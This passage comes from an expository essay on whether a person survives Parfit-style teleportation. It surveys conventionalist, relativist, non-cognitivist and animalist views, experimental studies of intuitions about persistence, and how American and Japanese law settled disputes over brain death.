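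Parfit stipulates that the machine works, so his readers always face Priya's second question. On Longenecker's version of conventionalism, then, attitudes settle only questions such as whether the machine is reliable, not the case that divides those readers.

### True for Mary, false for Jeremy

Saying that both camps are right about the same traveller requires a further step, which Miller (2022) takes in *Assessor Relative Conativism* with a story about a married couple. Mary's concerns follow psychological continuity, so she is happy to use the teleporter. Jeremy's concerns follow physical continuity, in her case as well as his own, so he begs her not to go.

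On a private version of conventionalism, Mary's attitudes decide whether she survives, so Jeremy is wrong about her and should calm down once he understands this. Miller sees no reason why he should, since he will go on living with, or without, whatever comes back, and his attitudes seem as legitimate as hers. We could give them different senses of "survive", one tied to Mary's attitudes and one to Jeremy's, but then they would be talking past each other. Jeremy could also see that Mary survives in one sense and not in the other, so he ought to feel torn, but he is simply terrified.

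Miller proposes that the same claim, that Mary will survive, is true relative to Mary and false relative to Jeremy. Its truth depends on the attitudes of whoever is assessing it, even if someone else made the claim. Mary and Jeremy really disagree, each is right by his or her own standards, and it makes sense for each to keep arguing. An onlooker, Freddie, who thinks survival requires both physical and psychological continuity, can agree with Jeremy about the teleporter but reject his belief that Mary would survive brain death. Miller's view also gives the sick baby's parents an answer. Relative to parents who care about psychological continuity, the baby survives only the treatment that preserves its mind.

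The difficulty arises when one person has to decide for another. Suppose Mary is in a coma, and Jeremy must decide whether she has an operation that she will survive relative to him but not relative to herself. Miller compares this to choosing someone's lunch. If Jenny likes Vegemite and Herbert doesn't, Jenny shouldn't give it to Herbert just because it is tasty relative to her. Similarly, Jeremy could go by Mary's attitudes and refuse the operation. But Miller leaves it open whether Jeremy should also give some weight to his own.

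The comparison with lunch creates a tension in the argument. Miller's case against the private version depends on Jeremy's attitudes being as relevant to Mary's survival as her own. But if he must defer to her attitudes when he decides for her, it is less clear why he may try to stop her from entering the teleporter when she is awake and wants to go. Perhaps he may plead with her but not lock the door. Although that limit is sensible in a marriage, it would be strange if she were about to die.

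### Survival sentences that express attitudes

In her 2024 paper, Miller makes the more radical proposal that sentences about survival are neither true nor false. On this view, when Martha says "I would survive teletransportation", she is expressing a disposition to treat the later person's experiences as her own and to care about that person as one cares about one's own future, rather than describing herself. Miller compares her sentence to "I claim that as mine", which does not report a belief, as "I believe that is mine" does. Philosophers call this kind of view non-cognitivism, and a better-known version holds that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval. Miller applies her view to ordinary cases too, including "I would survive eating salmon".

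In this paper, Annie refuses to use the teleporter, and her friend Freddie tells her that she would survive. Both know all the relevant facts. Miller thinks that no further discovery would, or should, change what Annie cares about. Even if someone showed that psychological continuity is what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one, Annie could reply that she cares about something else.

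On this account, Annie and Freddie are trying to align their attitudes. Freddie wants to travel with Annie, and he feels uneasy about welcoming a person on Mars whom she disowns in advance, as he might about ignoring her wishes for her funeral. He may also be recommending his attitude to her. Such a recommendation can change someone's attitude without giving them any new facts. For example, if a friend with good taste likes some curtains, you may look at them again and come to like them.

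On this view, neither side has made a mistake as long as its attitudes are fitting, and Miller allows that what counts as fitting may vary between people. But neither side has said anything true, so this isn't strictly a view on which both are right.

If Mary and Jeremy belong to a community that treats teleported people as survivors, the different views describe their argument as follows.

| View | "Mary will survive" | What Jeremy is doing when he denies it |
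|---|---|---|
| Different concepts | True in Mary's sense, false in Jeremy's | Talking past her |
| Private conventionalism | True | Making a mistake about her |
| Public conventionalism | True | Making a mistake about their community's customs, or resisting them |
| Assessor relativism | True for Mary, false for Jeremy | Contradicting her, correctly by his own standards |
| Non-cognitivism | Neither true nor false | Expressing a different attitude and trying to change hers |

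Non-cognitivism explains well why people fear a machine even when they know exactly what it does, but it has more trouble explaining how they reason about it. "If the traveller dies, the operator kills him" makes sense to someone with no attitude to the traveller, and people use such sentences in arguments as though "the traveller dies" could be true. Non-cognitivists about ethics face the same problem, and Miller assumes that their solutions will carry over. Another possible objection is that people treat a future pain as their own because they *believe* it will be theirs. Miller replies that many creatures seem to have such attitudes without first forming beliefs about their own persistence, though she grants that this needs more argument.

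### Olson's objection

The animalist Eric Olson thinks that most claims that both sides are right contain a hidden contradiction. In *Relativism and Persistence* (1997), he imagines that a machine tears a woman called Jane apart and arranges new atoms in the same way elsewhere. One observer says that Jane perished, and another, from a community with different customs, says that she did not. If both are right, Jane both perished and did not perish. People in an operating room cannot keep a patient alive by changing how they talk, because, as Olson puts it, words and thoughts "don't have magical powers".

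An appeal to vagueness would not help, because each observer would then be only half right. Olson therefore asks for a restatement of the two claims that shows they are consistent. This is easy for armies. Suppose an army replaces all its soldiers over a year. Americans call it the same army because the command is the same, and Canadians call it a new one because the soldiers have changed. Both are right if talk of armies is only a loose way of talking about soldiers and commands. To say the same about Jane, we would have to treat talk of people as a loose way of talking about particles. We would then have to deny our own existence and explain how there can be thoughts without a thinker.

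We could instead say that Jane survives by one community's standards and not by the other's, as a woman may be tall by one country's standards and not by another's. Olson replies that survival involves counting. If Jane survived, she and the woman who stepped out of the machine are one person, and otherwise they are two. Suppose that the woman who stepped out is now asleep. If Jane survives only by certain standards, then whether she is asleep also depends on those standards, and there is no such thing as simply being one and the same.

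The remaining option is that there were two people in Jane's place all along, one who perished and one who didn't, and that each community uses "Jane" for a different one. Olson points out that this requires a great many people, because for every standard a community might correctly adopt, there must be someone in your chair who meets it. You would also have no way of knowing which of them you were.

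Conventionalists can answer much of this. Those who say that beliefs determine what "I" refers to can answer the last point, since all the thinkers in your chair would be referring to the same person and none of them would be wrong. On counting, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller prefer to say that being the same person at different times is a relation between short-lived stages, not strict identity. Everyone can agree that a woman is asleep on Mars and on how she is related to the woman who entered the machine. Only whether she counts as Jane depends on attitudes. On this view, attitudes can settle that question without affecting how the machine works, just as a treaty can create a country without moving any soil.

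This last comparison answers the charge of magic, but it may not comfort Jane. People who learn that their country will cease to exist under a treaty may be sad, but they still expect to wake up the next morning.

### Merricks on what attitudes leave unchanged

Merricks (2001), in *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time*, argues that Mark Johnston's influential theory does not support conventionalism. Johnston had suggested that someone's concern for the future could reasonably extend to the person on Mars or stop short of him. The traveller would survive if it extended that far but not otherwise, so survival seems to depend on attitudes.

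Merricks argues that Johnston's theory works only if there are already two candidates for being the traveller, one that continues on Mars and one that ends on Earth, so that the traveller's concern can settle on one of them. A change of concern can then affect which candidate the traveller cares about, or which one we call by the traveller's name, but it doesn't change how long either one lasts. So Johnston's theory presupposes realism, the view that how long we last is never a matter of convention.

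Johnston could reply that the candidates aren't persons until they are the object of someone's concern, so attitudes do determine how long a *person* lasts. Merricks thinks that this changes the subject. When people argue about teleportation, they assume that a person goes in and a person comes out, and they want to know whether these are the same person. He accepts that convention may be enough for some practical purposes. If the heirs of Theseus sue for a ship whose planks have all been replaced, a court may have to decide whether it counts as his, even if a complete description would list several ship-like objects with different histories. But he doubts that we can treat our own survival so casually.

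In her 2009 paper, Miller grants that on some versions of conventionalism the candidates last as long as they do whatever our attitudes. A defender of those versions could reply that nobody ever wanted attitudes to affect how long the candidates last. If attitudes change only concern and reference, then those are what Martha and Phyllida differ about. Miller's stronger version avoids Merricks's argument because it makes practices part of what a person is and does not need ready-made candidates. Merricks accepts that something like this is plausible for nations. Whether the unified Germany is the Germany of 1948 may well depend on what everyone agrees to say. But this is plausible only because a nation seems to be nothing more than territory, people and conventions. If nations had souls, nobody would think that a change of convention could create or destroy one. The comparison therefore helps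 only those who already think that persons are like nations in this respect.

### Surviving by a change of mind

If attitudes can settle who survives, then changing someone's attitudes could turn a death into a survival. In an extreme case from Miller, you are stranded among people who behead everyone at a certain age. They expect to continue as eagles, and they treat each eagle as the person who was beheaded. Your turn is coming, and you are sure that you would die. Then you learn of a herb that would make you anticipate the eagle's experiences as your own, and the question is whether you should eat it.

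A conventionalist could simply say yes, but Miller doesn't recommend this, because people could then never be wrong about their own survival. Another reply is that the herb would have to change you so much that you would not survive eating it. Miller prefers two other replies. Perhaps genuinely anticipating an experience involves expecting that whoever has it will remember you, and the eagle won't remember you. Or perhaps conventionalists should require psychological continuity as well as the right attitudes.

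Neither of Miller's preferred replies helps with the teleporter, because the man on Mars remembers everything. Suppose a pill could make Phyllida look forward to waking up on Mars and leave her otherwise unchanged. On the private version, an operator who presses the button transports her if he has given her the pill and kills her if he has forgotten to. On a public version, a company whose machine kills its customers could make it safe by advertising for long enough, without changing the machine.

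Braddon-Mitchell and Miller count only attitudes that a person could keep under ideal reflection and with full knowledge of the facts. This rules out surviving as a dustbin, since a dustbin has no experiences for the person to anticipate. But they also think people's most basic desires are neither rational nor irrational, so fully informed people could still differ about teleportation. Both Phyllida's old attitude and her new one would meet the condition.

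Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West, whose view Miller describes, offer a more promising reply. They hold that when someone's attitudes change in this way, two overlapping persons share the stages of her life up to the trip. One ends in the cubicle and the other continues on Mars. The pill then doesn't save the person who was afraid of dying, because she ends in the cubicle anyway. But this view weakens the claim that attitudes decide who survives. If a woman asks before taking the pill whether she will live, her question has no single answer, because her "I" could refer to either person.

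The same problem arises without pills. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine a student who cares about her body when an eloquent lecturer defends the bodily criterion, and is ready to use the teleporter again when he moves on to psychological continuity. She can ask whether she is *right* to care about what she now cares about, a question that would make little sense if survival followed her desires. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suspect that she, like many people, thinks of being the same person as whatever relation she *ought* to care about, without assuming which relation that is. They believe there is no fact about what she ought to care about, and suggest that when she discovers this, she should revise her concept so that her desires settle whether she survives. But then Martha and Phyllida may not both be right now. They would both be right once they had adopted the revised concept, but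 until then each is looking for a fact that, on Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's view, doesn't exist.

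## Arguments that one side is mistaken

Most people who argue about the teleporter think the other side has made a mistake, as the error reading says, and try to show what it is. The best argument for the survival verdict starts from the fact that ordinary bodies keep replacing their matter, while the best argument for the death verdict starts from the claim that we are animals. Researchers have also tried to discredit common intuitions about survival by explaining why people have them.

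### Replacing a body slowly

Hidalgo, in *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022), argues that anyone who survives ordinary life would also survive the teleporter. Some cells in the gut last about five days, and by the age of fifty we have replaced about half the cells in our hearts. Scientists disagree about whether adults grow new brain cells, but molecules constantly enter and leave the existing ones. Hidalgo thinks it reasonable to guess that we exchange virtually all our atoms every few years. The teleporter also gives a person new matter in the old arrangement, but much faster. If speed makes no difference, the person survives both processes or neither.

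Hidalgo tests the premise about speed by imagining a slower teleporter. You can travel to Titan, a moon of Saturn, by spaceship or by a faulty teleporter, and either trip takes a year. On the spaceship, you lie in a coma while your metabolism gradually exchanges all your atoms. The teleporter takes your body apart bit by bit on Earth and builds it up bit by bit on Titan. Both trips interrupt your consciousness, and Hidalgo adds a drug on the spaceship that leaves your brain incapable of consciousness until you arrive. After six months, 70% of your body is new on either trip. Hidalgo asks whether you have merely changed or something else has replaced you. He thinks any percentage chosen as the boundary would be arbitrary, and concludes that the difference between change and replacement is only verbal.

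The premise about speed may well be true. Suppose a machine could replace every atom in your body within an hour, a few at a time and without disturbing anything, while you sat reading. It would be odd to say that this killed you just because it took an hour instead of several years.

But Hidalgo's two trips to Titan take the same time, so speed can't explain why they seem to differ. After six months, the spaceship is carrying a complete living man. The teleporter has left 30% of a body on Earth and assembled 70% of one on Titan, and it is doubtful that either part is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) quotes Olson's description of a life as an event in which an organism takes in particles, works them into its living fabric and expels those it no longer needs. The man on the spaceship takes in every new atom this way, whereas the atoms on Titan never become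 part of the body on Earth.

Hidalgo answers a similar objection, that the slow teleporter puts your body in two places at once, by saying that a man can survive while his severed arm is in another room, and a tuxedo still exists when part of it is at the dry cleaner's. But the man without his arm is still a living organism, and a tuxedo doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Someone who makes this objection also doesn't have to choose an arbitrary percentage. On the spaceship there is one living organism at 31%, at 53% and at 96%. On the slow teleporter, the organism ends when what is left of it on Earth can no longer keep itself alive. The exact moment may be unclear, as it is in many ordinary deaths.

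Speed could still matter indirectly, because an organism needs time to absorb new matter. If a machine replaced all your atoms at once, there would be no old body left to take in the new ones. Francescotti (2021) notes that it is tempting to think we could survive even the replacement of our organic parts with inorganic ones if it were gradual enough and preserved physical continuity. Hidalgo's slow teleporter works gradually but doesn't preserve that continuity.

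Hidalgo could ask why it should matter whether new atoms join an old body, if the result is the same. He makes a similar point about causes. When antibiotics were new, they were an abnormal way to survive an infection, but patients who took them still survived. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the teleporter only because it is unusual, but it doesn't answer the objection about organisms, because a patient who takes antibiotics remains one living organism throughout.

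In a more extreme case, the transmission to Titan fails, but a mad scientist next door happens to build someone exactly like you at that moment. Hidalgo suggests that if you would survive the teleporter, you would survive this too. Many who think you survive teleportation will disagree, because the psychological criterion requires a reliable cause and this is a coincidence. They can do so without giving up the main argument.

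The argument may not reassure a nervous traveller even if it succeeds. Hidalgo points out that someone who is sure she has no special reason to care about a replica could accept the comparison and conclude that she has little reason to care about her ordinary survival either.

### The death of an animal

Animalists can argue for the death verdict without appealing to anyone's intuition about teleporters:

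1. Each of us is a human organism.
2. The scanner brings the traveller's organism to an end.
3. The man on Mars is a different organism.
4. Therefore the traveller no longer exists, and the man on Mars is someone else.

The first premise, that you are numerically identical with an organism, is still a minority view in the debate about personal identity. It allows for people who are not animals, such as angels or robots, so the argument applies only to human travellers. One reason to accept it is the problem of the two thinkers in the cubicle, which arises if the traveller and his organism are different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another. When parents look at an ultrasound picture of a twelve-week-old foetus, they think they are seeing something that will be born, learn to speak and grow up. None of us is psychologically continuous with a foetus of that age, so the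 usual psychological views imply that none of us ever was one.

The second premise is hard to deny, although animalists disagree about when an animal continues to exist. Some say that it exists as long as its life processes continue. Others say that it exists as long as its parts stay organised in a way suited to life, so an intact corpse is still the same animal. The scanner ends the animal on either view, because it stops the traveller's life and destroys the organisation of his body.

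The third premise is more open to question. A frozen embryo can resume its life after years of inactivity, so perhaps the traveller's life pauses on Earth and resumes on Mars. An animalist can reply that the embryo keeps its structure while frozen, whereas none of the traveller's structure stays in place. The animalist David Mackie also holds that an organism survives only if it keeps the organisation that its natural development produced, and the man on Mars got his organisation from a machine. Someone who thinks the traveller survives could object that this requirement rules out surviving teleportation by definition.

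Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, gives a further reason to doubt that the man on Mars is the traveller. He imagines two societies that have a detailed scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica about Wittgenstein's work, to spare the man himself the ordeal. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If that would bring Wittgenstein back, there is no difference between reviving him and copying him. But there is surely a difference between the Rosetta Stone and a perfect replica of it. Olson's story is about copying people into computers, but he says the problem applies equally to teleporters.

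The problem is serious only if people are like stones in this respect. If every printed copy of a poem had been destroyed and someone reprinted it from a recording, we would say she had recovered the poem itself. A supporter of the psychological criterion could say that people are more like poems, although a poem can exist in many copies at once and most of us doubt that a person can. Olson thinks the duplication problem is only a symptom of some deeper difficulty.

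The most common objection to animalism concerns brain transplants. If surgeons put your brain into another body, the original organism would stay behind without a brain, so animalists have to say that you would stay behind too. They generally admit that this is unattractive but argue that the advantages of their view outweigh it. Someone who thinks that people go where their brains go can reject animalism and still hold that the traveller dies, since the scanner destroys his brain. But she needs a reason to think that the brain itself matters. If she thinks that people follow their brains only because brains carry their minds, she may find it hard to explain why the traveller doesn't follow his mind to Mars.

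### Which intuitions might be unreliable

If neither argument persuades the other side, it may help to ask why people find one verdict natural. Framing effects are one reason to distrust some judgments about copies. A more ambitious approach is to trace a whole class of judgments to a false belief.

*Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2015) reports eight studies testing whether adults intuitively think of the mind as separate from the body. In the first, 98 people read about a machine that duplicates a hamster called Jimmy, molecule for molecule. They learned six physical facts about Jimmy, such as that he has a limp, and six mental ones, such as that he is afraid of a cruel lab intern. They then rated how far each fact still applied to the original and to the duplicate, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). In later studies, the machine duplicated a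 human scientist or a robot, or destroyed Jimmy while rebuilding him elsewhere.

| What came out of the machine | Physical traits | Mental traits |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate hamster, original still alive | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Duplicate scientist, original still alive | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Duplicate robot, original still there | 5.93 | 5.94 |
| Hamster destroyed and rebuilt, first study | 6.14 | 5.17 |
| Hamster destroyed and rebuilt from new molecules, second study | 6.15 | 5.30 |
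| Hamster taken apart and rebuilt from his own molecules, second study | 6.47 | 6.10 |

Participants thought the machine copied the bodies of living things better than their minds. There was no such gap for the robot, for which they rated programmed abilities instead of mental traits. The gap was smaller when the machine used the hamster's original molecules. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people intuitively treat the mind as an essence tied to particular matter. They also think this is our default view, which we partly correct by reasoning. Participants who had to remember a complicated string of characters while reading about Jimmy showed a gap of 1.77 points for the duplicate, compared with 0.90 for those who had an easy string. That study had only 73 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

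If this explanation is right, it undermines the judgment that the traveller dies. Someone may suspect, without quite believing it, that the machine leaves the traveller's mind behind, and so feel that he dies. In Parfit's story the machine does not do this, since the man on Mars has all the traveller's memories and intentions. A preference for keeping the original molecules is no better founded, because one carbon atom is as good as another and the body replaces its atoms anyway.

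But the studies didn't ask whether the hamster survived, and the gap may have a different cause. One of the mental facts was that Jimmy vividly remembers his sister. A participant who thought the rebuilt hamster was a new animal might accept that his brain is exactly like Jimmy's but deny that he remembers her, since he has never met her. In that case, the judgment that Jimmy died would explain the low rating, rather than the reverse. This explanation is less plausible for a trait such as fear of the intern, which a new hamster could have. Many participants also evidently did not think the machine left Jimmy's mind behind. The average mental ratings for the rebuilt hamster were well above the midpoint of 4, and 20 of the 80 people in the first of those studies gave every trait the highest possible rating.

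Rose (2014), in *Persistence through function preservation*, tries to discredit intuitions about ordinary objects, but his explanation would more naturally cast doubt on the judgment that a person survives teleportation. In one study, 320 people read about a rowboat, an organism or a rock whose owner gradually replaced all its parts and later assembled the old parts into a second object. They rated which was the original on a scale from 1 (the one with new parts) to 7 (the one with the old parts). For the rowboat, the average was 2.79 when only the one with new parts still worked well and 5.03 when only the one with the old parts did. The pattern was similar for the rock, whose function was to relieve the owner's eczema.

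People even said that a rock could survive being ground to dust. In another study, 168 people judged a case in which a scientist hits a rock that supplies nutrients to some worms. On a scale where 7 meant complete agreement that the rock was not destroyed, the average for the pulverised rock was 5.13 if it went on feeding the worms and 3.28 if it stopped. The averages were almost the same when the rock was only dented, at 5.26 and 3.53. Whether the rock still fed the worms apparently affected people's judgments much more than whether it was still in one piece.

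Rose thinks these judgments depend on a superstitious view of nature as full of purposes, and that philosophers should ignore them. His explanation, applied to the teleporter, would be that people think the traveller survives because somebody on Mars goes on being a husband, a father and a writer. This is an extrapolation, since the cases in Rose's studies didn't involve people or teleporters.

Rose's evidence for the superstition is also weaker than his evidence that function matters. He asked 100 people whether they agreed that "Nature is driven to preserve things", and those who agreed more strongly were more inclined to say that a smashed rock had survived. But if this belief explained why function matters, it should make people more sensitive to whether the rock keeps its function. Rose tested for this interaction and did not find a significant one. Believers may have been more willing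 to say that a rock survives, whether or not it kept its function.

The explanation is also unlikely to apply to most philosophers who give the survival verdict. Rose cites experiments by Kelemen and colleagues (2013) in which students accepted 45% of unscientific statements about purpose, such as the claim that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Academics in the humanities accepted 21% and scientists 15%. All three groups accepted more when they had to answer quickly, but philosophers have had decades to think about the teleporter.

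### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Even if both explanations were right, and one camp had relied on a confused idea of the mind and the other on a confused idea of purpose, it would not follow that either verdict was false. The verdicts could hardly both be false if the traveller either survives or dies. If a man believes that his train leaves at six because he dreamed it, the dream gives him no reason to believe it, but the train may still leave at six. Rose acknowledges that he has described when people think objects persist and has made no claim about when they actually do.

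Discrediting an intuition also doesn't discredit other reasons for the same verdict. Hidalgo argues without mentioning functions, and an animalist can agree that the mind depends entirely on the brain and that no atom is special. Their arguments do depend on other intuitions, such as that we survive ordinary metabolism or that each of us was once a foetus. Someone who wanted to discredit those too would need an explanation that didn't discredit the intuitions behind her own view.

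### A mistake that both sides could share

Someone about to press the button probably wants to know whether she will find herself on Mars or whether everything will stop, not whether her metabolism or chain of psychological connections will continue. She may assume that the answer is a deep fact, beyond anything the engineers could tell her about bodies and minds. Parfit denied that there is any such further fact. If he was right, a traveller who looks forward to Mars and one who dreads oblivion may both be wrong to assume that there is one.

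Forstmann and Burgmer's idea of an essence could explain how this mistake leads people to opposite verdicts. Two people might both believe that some unmeasurable quality makes the traveller who he is, but disagree about whether a radio signal can carry it. Hidalgo likewise calls the distinction between you and your replica a "gripping illusion", though he thinks that we survive teleportation if we survive ordinary life.

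Even a question that Parfit calls empty can have an answer, so giving up the deep fact doesn't rule out either verdict. An animalist can say that the traveller dies in the same ordinary way as an oak does when someone burns it, even if an exactly similar oak appears elsewhere. On that view, the people who say the traveller dies are right, though many of them may be wrong about why. Unlike the vague reading, this version of the error reading allows one side's verdict to be correct.

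### Disagreement among experts

A question can have a right answer even if intelligent, well-informed people have disagreed about it for decades. In 1900, many physicists and chemists believed in atoms, but others, including Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald, thought they were at best a useful fiction. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far tiny particles in a liquid should drift if molecules were constantly colliding with them. Within a few years Jean Perrin's measurements matched the calculation, and by 1909 Ostwald had changed his mind.

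To infer indeterminacy from disagreement, we must assume that people would have agreed by now if there were an answer. This assumption is reasonable when everyone has the relevant evidence and knows how to use it, but physicists in 1900 did not yet have the evidence to settle the matter.

People can be torn about how to classify something even when the question has an answer. Rose describes a study by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) in which college students, and even biology professors, had to decide quickly whether various things were alive. They tended to count moving things such as rivers as alive and to deny that plants were. Biologists know that plants are alive, and their hasty answers don't make "alive" indeterminate. So even if everybody already knows what the teleporter does and the only remaining question is how to classify it, conflicting intuitions about "death" are not enough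 to show that nothing settles how the word applies. Sider's case for indeterminacy also needs his claims about usage and naturalness.

### Why asking the traveller doesn't help

Perrin's measurements could settle the dispute about atoms because they would probably have come out differently if atoms did not exist. The obvious experiment with the teleporter, sending someone through and asking whether he survived, would come out the same whether or not he did. Like the narrator's wife in Parfit's story, the man on Mars will sincerely say yes, even if he is a new person with the same apparent memories as the traveller.

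Probability theory makes the problem precise. The odds of survival after hearing the report equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(he reports surviving | the traveller survived) / P(he reports surviving | the traveller died)

If the machine works as Parfit describes, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the odds stay the same. Sending a thousand people would not help, because each report leaves the odds unchanged. The reports would be good evidence that the machine does not damage people's memories, but neither camp doubts that.

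Taking the man on Mars at his word would assume that the teleporter preserves the person who enters it, which is what people disagree about. When a patient wakes from an anaesthetic and says that she feels fine, nobody wonders whether she is a new person with the patient's memories, because we already believe that an anaesthetic leaves the same person in the bed.

There can be a fact about who you are even if you can't tell from your own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that scans you harmlessly in one box and assembles a duplicate in an identical one. Two people wake up, and each thinks, for the same reasons, that he is the one who walked in. Neither can work out whether he is right, but the technicians know which box you entered. With the teleporter, the technicians can watch every step on both planets and still disagree about whether the traveller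 died.

If a discovery ever settles the matter, it will therefore have to be about what we are or what our words mean. More trips won't settle it, though regular use of the machine might still end the disagreement. Everyone who arrived would say they had survived, and anyone the machine had killed would be unable to say otherwise. Public opinion would probably move towards the survival verdict even if every trip were fatal.

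## How the law handled disagreement over brain death

Many legislatures have had to decide whether a patient is dead when his brain has stopped working but his heart has not, though none has had to decide whether a teleporter kills people. Philosophers can disagree about death for decades without much harm, but doctors with such a patient have to decide whether to turn off his ventilator. If a surgeon removes his heart for a transplant, whether the surgeon kills him depends on whether he was already dead.

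### A dead brain and a beating heart

Suppose a head injury permanently stops a motorcyclist's whole brain. He is permanently unconscious and cannot breathe for himself, but a ventilator fills his lungs, so his heart keeps beating and his skin stays warm. Better resuscitation in the late 1950s and early 1960s left doctors with more and more patients who had irreversible brain damage (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023, *Death pluralism*). In the late 1960s, a committee at Harvard Medical School and several other medical bodies proposed that a patient like the motorcyclist is already dead. At least 83 countries now have protocols for diagnosing this condition, which doctors call brain death.

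The usual argument for the proposal is that an organism is alive only while it functions as an integrated whole, and that the brain does the integrating. Critics point to how much a body can do without a working brain. Advisory Board (2022) reports that brain-dead patients can go through puberty or carry a pregnancy. The hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, may keep producing a hormone that regulates the body's water. Doctors kept the body of one American girl, Jahi McMath, going for years after diagnosing brain death, because her parents objected to ending treatment and went to court. Some experts thought the doctors had misdiagnosed her. But people who accept a diagnosis can still disagree about whether the patient is dead. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues know of people who dispute whether the continued hormone production matters, but of nobody who denies that it can happen.

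A third position is that the body's functions are irrelevant to whether a person is dead. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that we are minds, so we cease to exist when we irreversibly lose the capacity for consciousness, even if the organism lives on. On this "higher-brain" view, the motorcyclist is dead, and so is a patient who breathes unaided but will never be conscious again.

Doctors are divided too. In *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, 54% of 192 respondents said brain death and cardiac death are not the same state, and 45% said they are. Yet 69% had said they were comfortable diagnosing brain death because it is conceptually equivalent to the patient's death. At least 45 neurologists must have said both that the two states differ and that brain death is equivalent to the patient's death, though some may have meant only that the two conditions differ medically.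 In *The Understanding of Human Death by Polish Early Career Pre-Specialist Physicians*, only 7% of respondents accepted the official Polish position that a brain-dead patient's body is dead. The others said the body was still alive with limited functions. A supporter of the higher-brain view could agree with them and still insist that the patient himself had died.

### One rule for everyone

In the United States, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws responded with the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), a model law for the states to enact. The American Bar Association approved it in February 1981. Under the Act, someone is dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of their entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. Pope's *Brain Death Statutes* cites a count of 40 of 56 American jurisdictions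 that have adopted the Act, and the rest have similar rules.

Meeting either standard is enough for a patient to be legally dead, whatever he or his family believes, so the "or" between the standards doesn't let anyone choose between two concepts of death. The drafters' introductory note describes the second standard as a way to recognise new techniques for determining death, needed because a ventilator can hide the traditional signs. On this account the two standards are ways of detecting the same thing, just as a blood test and an ultrasound scan can each show that a woman is pregnant. The drafters treat the time of death as a fact for courts to establish from expert testimony when it is in doubt.

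This fits the error reading best, since it implies that a family who thinks the motorcyclist is alive is wrong. Verheijde, Rady and Potts (2018), in *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, note that presidential commissions in 1981 and 2008 both based the whole-brain standard on a biological definition of death. Verheijde and colleagues think neuroscience casts doubt on that definition.

But a legislator could vote for the same Act without believing any of this. Legislators set the voting age at eighteen because officials need a line they can apply, not because they think they have discovered when people become mature. Several other ages would also have worked. Similarly, someone who thought that nothing settles whether the motorcyclist is dead could still want every hospital to use the same rule. The law already separates declaring someone dead from discovering that they are dead.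 Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues point out that a court can declare a missing passenger dead after a plane crash even though nobody has found a body.

### New Jersey's exemption

New Jersey recognised both standards in 1991 but added an exemption. A doctor may not declare a patient dead by the brain standard if she has reason to believe that this would violate his personal religious beliefs. She must instead wait until his heart and breathing have stopped for good. She can learn of his beliefs from his medical records, his family or anyone else who knows about them. Insurers may not refuse to cover him solely because of his beliefs about brain death. If the motorcyclist belonged to a faith that rejects brain death, he would be legally dead in a Philadelphia hospital but still alive under the law in one across the river in Camden, New Jersey.

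New Jersey's legislators could grant the exemption without believing that the man's religion keeps him alive. A government can excuse pacifists from military service while thinking they are wrong about war, and this exemption can be toleration of the same kind. The statute's wording makes this easier, because it covers when a doctor shall *declare* someone dead, whereas under the Uniform Act a person who meets either standard "is dead". When doctors use the brain standard in New Jersey, the official time of death is when the confirming tests end. The patient's brain had obviously stopped before then, so that time is a convenient one to put on the certificate and isn't meant to be the moment of death.

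The vague reading gives another justification for the exemption. If nothing settles whether the motorcyclist is dead, the state can let him use a different criterion for death without ignoring any fact. But then it is hard to see why his reasons should have to be religious. An atheist who is convinced that people live as long as their hearts beat gets no exemption, and religious freedom explains this restriction better than vagueness does.

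Other states have made smaller concessions. According to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (Ludka, Hurse and Brummett 2025), New York and California require hospitals to accommodate objecting families for a reasonable period, after which the hospitals can withdraw support. Illinois requires hospitals to have policies for taking a patient's religious beliefs into account when recording the time of death. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues report that Israel, like New Jersey, allows religious objections to a declaration of brain death.

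### Japan's donor card

Japan's *Act on Organ Transplantation* (1997) started from the opposite default, counting brain death as death only for people who had agreed to it in advance. According to The Japan Times' *More organ transplants* (2010), surgeons could take organs only from someone aged fifteen or over who had accepted brain death as actual death and had said in writing that he wanted to be a donor, and his family also had to approve. Of two patients with identical injuries, one could therefore be legally dead and the other legally alive because only one had filled in a card.

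Of the three laws, this one comes closest to the plural reading, and it resembles the versions of conventionalism on which a person's own attitudes help decide whether he survives. But the choice was open only to potential organ donors, so the resemblance is limited. A man who believed that brain death is death but did not want to donate his organs did not count as dead when his brain stopped. If his beliefs about death were what made the difference, his wishes about donation should not have mattered. The rule makes more sense as a way to permit transplants without forcing anyone to accept brain death as death.

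A revision came into force on 17 July 2010. Aruga (2011) explains in *Revised Organ Transplant Act and Critical Care Physicians* that a family's consent is now sufficient if the patient left no declaration, including when the patient is a child. Someone who has refused to be a donor still cannot become one. The revision makes the law harder to explain in terms of the patient's attitudes, because a man who never thought about brain death may now count as dead because of what his relatives think.

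The table shows whether doctors may treat the motorcyclist as dead while his heart is still beating.

| Law | He left no instructions | He refused brain death and donation on religious grounds | He accepted both in writing and his family agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, 1997–2010 | No | No | Yes |
| Japan since July 2010 | If his family consents to donation | No | Yes |

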